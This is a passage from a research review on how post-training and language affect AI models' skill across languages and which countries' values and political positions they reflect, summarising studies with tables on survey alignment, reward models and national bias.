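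The tests also differed in difficulty, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The reward model in *The Language Barrier* reached only 63.3% even in high-resource languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which used preferences between Reddit answers, tested a method for adapting reward models to new languages. The method raised accuracy in Korean from 57% to only 63%, while Hong's English-trained models achieved 72–73% in Korean. But a harder test can't explain why accuracy in *The Language Barrier* fell to chance only in the low-resource languages.

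The most plausible reading is that English comparisons transfer well to languages the base model already handles well, and poorly to those it barely handles. None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining text in one language while holding everything else constant, so they don't show how much is enough. Similarity to a major language doesn't ensure that transfer works well. Luxembourgish is close to German, uses the same script and has a fairly strong presence online, yet *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that transfer alone rarely produced robust systems for it. Transfer worked best when combined with data in Luxembourgish.

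### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The broadest experiment on transfer uses no reward models. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages and once on an equal mix of all 11. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on new problems of the same types.

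| Training language | Gain in English | Gain in Swahili | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 17.3 | 8.6 wider |
| Equal mix of 11 languages | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.1 wider |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 32.2 | 11.8 narrower |

Training in English improved performance in Swahili two thirds as much as in English, so the gap between the two languages grew. Training in Swahili narrowed the gap and still gave English about four fifths of the gain it would have had from training in English. A developer that cared about both languages would lose fairly little by using more Swahili.

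Of the eleven languages, Swahili also gained the most from training in the same language. This counts against a strict pretraining bottleneck, at least for problems with checkable answers. On problem types absent from the training data, English training produced smaller gains of 9.1 points in English and 5.9 in Swahili.

Part of the transfer may depend on reasoning in English. In the results above, the models received a bonus for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. Rewarding them for reasoning in the language of the question instead reduced the gains in the training languages by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model, with larger losses in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Dobler and colleagues also found that some combinations of model and training language caused large losses in other languages on unfamiliar tasks, so a good average can hide a large loss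 in one language.

### Using the gap as a training signal

A model that answers better in English than in other languages can be trained on its own answers. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 answer the same requests in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, then translate its answers between English and the other languages. For a request in Russian, for example, they treated the answer translated from English as better than the one originally written in Russian. For a request in English, they treated the original answer as better than one translated from another language. They trained the model on these preferences using DPO with an added term that raised the probability of the preferred answers, then repeated the process with the improved model.

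This is one of the few experiments with more than one round. The table shows the English score minus the average score in the other languages, in percentage points. For open-ended requests, the score is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, GPT-4 as judge | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| Open-ended requests, GPT-4o as judge | 19.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
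| Mathematics, four training languages | 23.1 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Mathematics, five languages left out | 38.2 | 25.4 | 23.9 |

On open-ended requests, whether the gap in points narrowed depends on the judge. With GPT-4's scores, the gap grew slightly overall, although the ratio between the scores fell from 2.0 to 1.8, while with GPT-4o's scores the gap halved. The mathematics results are more convincing because they don't depend on a judge, and the gap narrowed whether one compares scores, error rates or log-odds. English accuracy also rose, from 70% to 72%, so the gap didn't narrow because of a decline in English.

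Nearly all the narrowing of the gap between English and other languages happened in the first round. This makes sense because the method relies on English answers being better, so its signal weakens as other languages catch up. Some of the early improvement came from Llama 3 answering in the right language more often. Before training, it answered about a fifth of the Swahili mathematics problems in the wrong language, and afterwards it almost never did.

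The method worked less reliably in lower-resource languages. In a separate run with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, judged by GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai but only from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. English rose from 35.1% to 39.3%, so its lead over Thai shrank from 32.3 to 11.2 points, while its lead over Swahili grew by about 3 points. Using Google Translate instead of the model's own translations raised the final Swahili win rate to 3.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training can't fully make up for a lack of pretraining data in such languages.

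### Learning from little data

If a language has only a few comparisons, a developer can try to find a starting point from which they will go further. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, did this by practising on other languages. For each practice language $\tau$, the method takes a trial training step and measures the error that remains. It then adjusts the starting parameters $\omega$ to reduce

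$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\tau\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on that language's comparisons and $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step. The aim is a model that learns quickly from a small amount of new data, even if it isn't yet good at any particular language.

With 100 comparisons in the target language, meta-learning raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the alternatives. The advantage shrank with more data, and at 40,000 comparisons in French, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better after ordinary joint training on several languages (73.7%) than after meta-learning (71.4%). The practice languages didn't need to be related to the target. Practising on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada prepared the model for French about as well as practising on French's close relatives.

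However, French is not a low-resource language. The researchers simulated scarcity by withholding data, so the base model may have been far better at French than it would be at Kamba. They also didn't measure gains in English, so the results can't show whether any gap narrowed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, studied Tibetan, a language that really is short of data. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a small amount of SFT, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers close in meaning to a reference answer, even if the wording differed. A second reward discouraged mixing Tibetan with Chinese. They compared this method with SFT on all the data.

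| Task and measure | Full SFT | Semantic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, share of comparisons won | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation, later score on Chinese reading | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines, share of comparisons won | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Headlines, later score on Chinese reading | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Semantic rewards produced better headlines, while full SFT produced better translations but weakened the model's Chinese more. Full SFT on translation could therefore narrow the gap between Tibetan and Chinese more, but partly by making the model worse at Chinese. GPT-5.2 judged the comparisons, and its reliability in Tibetan is uncertain. The researchers also left out long headline examples because Qwen's tokenizer splits Tibetan into so many tokens.

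The order of training steps also matters. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries to generate lessons in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu, and trained two models as language tutors. Gemma 3's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 26.8 to 28.1 with DPO alone, to 34.0 with SFT alone, and to 35.9 with SFT followed by DPO. Belay and colleagues explain that DPO trains a model to prefer some answers over others but is a poor way to teach it a language, so a model that knows little Tigrinya needs good examples first.

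These tutors teach English speakers and explain in English, so the gains don't show that the models got better at talking to someone in Hausa. The study also has no comparable English score from which to calculate a gap. Across the ten languages, the difference between GPT-5.2's highest and lowest scores for Llama 3 fell from 8.0 points to 3.9. For Gemma 3, the difference stayed at about 5 points, although scores rose in every language.

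## Surveys that compare models with people in different countries

The experiments on transfer mostly measured skill rather than norms. To find out whose norms a finished model expresses, researchers give it questionnaires written for people and compare its answers with those of respondents in each country.

Most of this research draws on the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a test that combines 353 WVS questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

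### Scoring a model against a country

For each multiple-choice question, Durmus and colleagues record the probability that the model assigns to each option, $P$, and the share of a country's respondents who chose it, $Q$. With $M$ as the midpoint between the two, the agreement score is

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \quad \text{where } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

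The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The score is 1 if the model and the country answer identically and 0 if they have no answer in common. Averaging over all the questions gives one score per country.

In one question, respondents choose whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The table shows the scores for three countries, assuming that everyone who didn't choose a strong economy chose a good democracy.

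| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Divergence | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.60 | 0.22 |

For the United States, the midpoint is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The two $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms are 0.27 and 0.15, their average is 0.21, and its square root is 0.45. The United States is the model's closest match but not a good one, because two in five Americans chose an answer that the model almost never gives.

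This score also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement and a model always answers "agree", the score is 0, just as it would be if the model always answered "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. On a five-point scale running from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.25 if the model answers "agree" and 1 if it answers "strongly disagree".

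### The lean towards Western countries

Durmus and colleagues tested one model from Anthropic, the company where they worked. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a similar lean using a different measure, the Inglehart-Welzel map, which reduces ten survey questions to two coordinates. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance and participation. The other runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the questions by axis. Trusting other people, signing petitions and accepting homosexuality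 move a respondent towards self-expression, while believing that God is very important and that abortion is never justifiable moves them towards tradition.

Researchers draw the map by putting the answers on a common scale and combining them with weights that preserve as much of the variation between respondents as possible. They can then give a model the same questions, plot its answers on the map and measure the straight-line distance to each country's position.

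Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the questions, telling each to answer as an average human being. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, whose answers also clustered towards self-expression.

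### Naming a country in the prompt

A user or developer can specify a country in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a person born and living in a particular country, the average distance between its answers and that country's survey position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Across the three newest models they tested, naming the country brought the answers closer to the survey position for 71–81% of countries.

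Naming a country in the prompt can also bring out a stereotype. In the Pew data, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. Anthropic's model gave that answer a probability of only 0.8% by default. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, more than twice the share of Russians who gave that answer.

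Newer models seem to do better. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, and used their own version of the map, which has smaller units. When the prompt named no country, the models' average distances from the 40 countries ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of this map, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

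Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The answers also looked dated. On average, they best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the country's latest one, and naming the year barely helped. This lag can't be negative, because there is no later survey to match, so random errors inflate the average and the true lag is probably shorter.

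Asking a model to predict a population's answers is different from asking for the model's own. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of asking 101 WVS questions, all in the local language. The table shows how much closer the answers came to local opinion than the model's ordinary English answers, which were 0.31 to 0.37 away from it. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

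| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Predicting worked best for three of the models. But an ordinary user is more likely to mention where they are from, or simply to write in their own language, and these cues had little effect. The models could therefore know a fair amount about opinion in Jordan without using it when talking to a Jordanian. (The Gemini figures cover fewer questions, because it often declined to answer.)

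Even the best reductions look small, but part of the gap is unavoidable with this method because the models had to choose a single option. If a country splits evenly between two options, either choice leaves a gap of 0.5. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Survey answers may also differ from the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for help with ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated the advice for individualism on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local survey answers, with the largest difference in Nigeria (1.85). In Japan, it was 0.43 points less individualist.

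Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes. But a model that gave everyone similar advice would produce the same pattern, because Japan had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries and Nigeria the least. The size of the average gap is also hard to interpret because a 3 may not mean the same thing on the two scales being compared. For example, a rating of advice about arranged marriage is compared with answers to a survey question about whether divorce is justifiable.

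### How much of the result is noise

These comparisons assume that a model has stable views to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question this assumption and two others in the field: that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability of twelve models on the ten questions behind the map. They repeated one prompt ten times, and also tried 30 wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they calculated

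$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ are the standard deviations of the answers to the repeated prompt, of the answers across wordings, and of the twelve models' average answers, respectively. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the 117 scorable model-question pairs (42%). A more expensive model was not always steadier, since GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

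Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. That study averaged over ten wordings, but all ten were neutral in tone, so the averaging did not account for the effect of tone. Showing that one model is closer to Sweden and another to New Zealand requires much better evidence than a single point on the map for each.

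Refusals can also keep a model off the map. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, so it could not be placed. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, could not be placed either. Dropping such questions would not solve the problem, because they are among those that separate countries most clearly.

The Western lean still appeared again. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from China, fell in the self-expression half of the map when the tone was neutral. The noise doesn't rule this out, because $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures differences between models, not between countries. Suppose the models' average answers on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 1, and one model averages 8 with a combined noise of 1.2. Its ratio is 1.2, so it fails the test, and researchers can't reliably say whether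 it is more tolerant than the other models. But they can be confident that it differs from a country whose average is 2.

Models lean much less consistently on the traditional–secular axis. Those tested by Nguyen and Ahmad ranged from well inside the traditional half of the map to far beyond the secular end of the area they plotted. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT models' positions differed on this axis. In Daryani and colleagues' tests, three models made countries slightly too traditional, while Qwen made them too secular. The evidence is therefore stronger that models lean towards self-expression by default than that they share a complete set of Western values.

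Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which could have contributed to the lean but is unlikely to explain all of it. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that using local languages made little difference in their tests.

### Which stage of training is responsible

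A survey of a finished model, like a test of skill, can't show which stage of training caused the result. Anthropic's model learned mostly from English text, received most of its human feedback from North Americans, and was trained on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Any of these could have affected whose opinions it matched.

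Comparing successive models doesn't solve this. GPT-3.5 gave more secular answers than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which OpenAI added between the two models, may have caused the shift, but they note that the training data may also have changed.

The GPT results offer a rough check on whether the gap between countries keeps growing. The difference between a model's distances to the farthest and nearest countries was 4.9 units for GPT-3.5, 3.3 for GPT-4, 4.1 for GPT-4-turbo and 3.9 for GPT-4o. The gap did not grow steadily, but four models are too few to rule out a growing trend, especially when a change of tone can move a model by 2.4 units.

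A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to which population's answers it matches. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested models from the United States, Poland and China and found that none matched its home population best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents, but it was also by far the smallest of the three, so this may reflect limited capability more than Western influence in its training.

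### Whether a national average is the right target

Reading a high agreement score as good and a low one as bad assumes that a model ought to reproduce national opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues explicitly decline to assume this, and Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluations should describe the values a model expresses without prescribing them.

People in the same country disagree. To match American opinion on democracy and the economy perfectly, a model would have to choose the economy 41% of the time. Each user would then get a partly random answer, which doesn't represent anyone. Always giving the majority answer would be more consistent, but would ignore two in five Americans. On a question like this, a model could instead explain both views, although it would get no credit for this on a multiple-choice test.

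National averages also hide which groups a model matches poorly. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided respondents in three countries by sex, age and education. They then gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups it matched worst, all of them American. Its average error on those groups fell by 17%, but groups of older Chinese people then became the worst matched.

People also don't necessarily want advice that follows local custom. *Whose Norms?* (2026) treats cultural norms and personal preferences as competing targets, and finds that post-training moves some models towards one and some towards the other. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to keep working after marriage may want to know what her family will expect, or may want help resisting those expectations. A majority can also favour treating a minority badly. Eren and colleagues cite research in which models less aligned with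 Western populations more often produced answers that conflicted with human-rights principles.

But leaving models as they are also favours some populations, and few of the people who use these models had any say in the current default.

One alternative is to ask people which answers they prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models. In the first turn of each conversation, participants saw answers from up to four models and rated them from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

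The rankings depended on whom the researchers asked. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. PRISM is also a limited guide to global opinion because all the participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

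Even within one country, no model was most people's first choice. In a sample chosen to resemble the US population, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when shown beside three others, compared with 25% if ratings were random. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and people disagreed widely about its importance.

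## Experiments on which countries' views post-training favours

Researchers test whether a model's lean towards some countries' views came from pretraining or post-training by asking it the same questions before and after post-training. Post-training has amplified the lean if the base model already had a weaker version of it, and has created the lean if the base model had none or leaned the other way.

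### Agreement with the United States

Ryan and colleagues used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven of these countries had answered: the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia. The table shows Llama 2's agreement with Americans minus its agreement with people in three of the other countries, on a scale where full agreement is 100.

| Compared with | Base | Chat | Change |
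|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other three chat models showed similar trends. The shift appeared whether people or GPT-4 had judged the answers used in training. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil didn't change significantly relative to agreement with the United States, so the models moved towards a group of countries rather than the United States alone.

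Only the result for China clearly shows an existing gap being amplified. The gap with Jordan started near zero, and the one with Nigeria reversed. Before post-training, every model's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', which is odd for a model like Llama 2 that was pretrained mostly on English. This could be a result of guessing. Suppose that 50% of Nigerians and 70% of Americans agree with a statement. A base model that can't do the task and splits its probability evenly will match the Nigerian figure. If post-training then teaches it to answer properly, and it agrees with a probability of 65%, it will appear to have moved from Nigerian views towards American ones.

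*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found that post-training made a model understate the variety of people's opinions more for seven countries, including Nigeria, China and Brazil, than for five rich Western ones. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from these countries and asked how each person would answer six questions. The spread of answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about 1.2 times the real spread for both groups. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 81% of the real spread for the Western countries but only 43% for the others, and later post-training changed these figures little.

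The finished model therefore made Nigerians seem more alike than they are. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that every respondent would say a man is never justified in beating his wife, but Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. Most people would want a model to give that answer itself, but it describes Kenyan opinion poorly.

The base model's excess spread suggests that some of its answers were random, which could have hidden an existing gap. The pattern also isn't universal, since the two groups of countries differed by at most 8 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 9B.

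### A reward model's ranking of countries

Ryan and colleagues also tested how Starling's reward model ranks countries. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. They reversed the rankings for unflattering questions. In the average ranking, the United States came above every country except Morocco. For the roughly 20 countries that Americans had rated in a 2017 Gallup poll, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the Americans' ranking.

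Starling was trained with this reward model but didn't adopt its ranking of countries. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability each language model gave to the same answers, Starling's ranking stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral, and correlated poorly with the reward model's. They suggest that few of the training prompts were about the merits of countries, so the reward model would have had little effect on Starling's ranking. The ranking method may also have mattered, because the probability of a sentence depends partly on how common the country's name is, which models learn mostly in pretraining.

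Reward models get some of their preferences from the pretrained models they are built on, not only from the people or models that judge answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. Both companies are American, so the maker's country can't explain this difference. Post-training narrowed the difference, which became small with about 100,000 comparisons, although reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

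### Taking sides in disputes

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested which country a model sides with in a dispute. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One country blames a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country was more justified.

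The researchers filled in the scenarios with all 28 pairs of eight countries, including China, the United States, France and Indonesia. They varied which country was the aggressor and which one the text named first. They asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and its opponent for the second, while a model that merely tends to output the word "China" would choose it both times. The main results use the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which preferences usually reversed between the two questions. A looser rule that kept 75 scenarios produced effects in the same directions.

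The table gives the average log-odds of siding with China when the questions were in English. Zero is neutral, and a negative score means that the model tends to side with China's opponent. (The base scores for LLaMA and Gemma are approximate.)

| Model | Maker's country | Base | Post-trained | Odds of siding with China, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | 0.48 → 0.06 |
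| LLaMA 3 8B | United States | −0.2 | −0.96 | 0.8 → 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −0.25 | −1.01 | 0.8 → 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 → 18.4 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 → 1.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 → 0.90 |

To turn log-odds into odds, raise $e$ to that power. Qwen's base score gives $e^{-0.15}=0.86$, or a 46% chance of siding with China on a typical question. Its final score gives $e^{2.91}=18.4$, or a 95% chance. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 21. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the final odds, not the size of the change.)

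Qwen favoured China on every type of dispute, from export controls (+0.54) to sovereignty (+4.95). The preference was much stronger against Japan and the United States (more than +4.3 each) than against Indonesia (+0.78). Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its odds on one question from about 22 to 4, which is still a clear preference. When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so memorised facts about China can't be the whole explanation.

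### Whether models favour their maker's country

Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models, all but Yi, shifted in the direction associated with the maker's country or region. For the three Western models, this means only that they became less favourable to China. Post-trained Mistral, made by a French company, scored −1.46 on France in English, so it sided with France only about one time in five.

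The Chinese models don't form a clear group either. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score is too close to zero to distinguish from neutral. GLM went from a strong lean against China to almost none, which could also have happened if its developer had trained it to be neutral.

Seven models is also a very small sample. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a result at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but this depends partly on GLM, whose base version is unusual. It already strongly favoured some countries over others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training may have included examples of instructions. Without GLM, the two p-values rise to 0.22 and about 0.07.

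The choice of test matters even more for Qwen. Bladon and Bent also had each post-trained model explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Over 60 answers, Qwen chose China and its opponents almost equally often, because it tended to choose whichever country was option B. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but with odds of only 2.3. Mistral and Gemma chose China in only 25–30% of their answers. Someone reading the answers would find the obvious bias in the two Western models. GLM's score, which had been nearly neutral at −0.10, fell to −2.47. The base models didn't take this version of the test, so it can't show how post-training changed them.

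Other studies have found no simple link between a model's national bias and its developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the people involved. Both groups of models were slightly more willing to help weaken someone from the United States or an allied country than someone from China or one of its allies. The study found no sign that this bias depended on where the developer was based. The effect was small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points, and with only 12 models per country the study could easily have missed a modest difference between American and Chinese developers.

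*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that, of eight models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest to the United States in cultural values. DeepSeek's models were also the furthest from China. These results come from finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training, but they are evidence against a general rule that models reflect their makers' national values.

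*Whose Norms?* compared models before and after post-training and also found no common direction. Its scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference, such as waiting for the host at a meal in India when one would rather eat while the food is hot. If post-training generally taught American individualism, models should become more willing to put the preference first. Llama became much more willing and Qwen slightly more, but DeepSeek, Mistral and OLMo moved towards following the custom. The maker's country doesn't predict the direction, since the two American models, Llama and OLMo, moved in opposite directions, as did the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The developers' stated goals may help explain the differences. Meta says it used human feedback to make Llama helpful and safe, which could encourage deference to what a user wants, but such descriptions are too general to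 establish a cause.

The effect of the developer's country probably depends on the subject. Messing compared nine recent models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China's leaders and institutions, in both English and Chinese. A Chinese developer has legal and commercial reasons to care about those answers, and much less reason to care whether its model's advice about family life sounds American.

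### The language of the question

The language of the prompt can change which side a model takes. When Bladon and Bent switched their prompts from English to French, post-trained Mistral's score on France rose from −1.46 to +0.45, meaning that its odds of siding with France rose from 0.23 to 1.6. Part of this change may come from the method, which compares only the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". Mistral gave these two answers a combined probability of 9% in English and 60% in French, so the English score is weak evidence of how it would usually reply.

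The results for Chinese suggest that some of the language effect comes from pretraining. The table shows how much each model's score on China rose when the scenario and question were in Chinese instead of English.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| LLaMA | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi | +0.22 | +0.88 |
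| GLM | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Average | +0.32 | +0.52 |

All seven base models became more favourable to China. Most of the changes were small, but if the directions were random, all seven would agree only about 1.6% of the time. Post-training made the effect larger in some models and reversed it in others, and the average change was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.66). Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the base models may have been responding to that style rather than to Chinese in general.

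Chinese state news affects models through pretraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pretrained Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese text, and each time applied standard post-training in English. After the model was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

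This contradicts the strong claim in Bladon and Bent's title, since here the data changed the answers and post-training didn't undo the change. But the experiment used English post-training on a model trained on little Chinese, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer also collected thousands of judgements in Chinese.

The same pattern appears in other languages. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated its tests on newer models, covering 38 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. The less press freedom a country had, the more pro-government the answers in its language were compared with those in English (correlation −0.89). Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows this pattern for GPT-5.5.

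The widest comparison of languages concerns the war in Ukraine. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages. Half the statements expressed a Russian view, such as that NATO's expansion is substantially responsible for the war, and half expressed a Ukrainian one. The score is average agreement with the Russian statements minus average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 to 100.

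The average leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official. Answers leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where people viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and more towards Ukraine in those of countries that had given more aid relative to the size of their economies (an absolute correlation of 0.71 across 41 donors).

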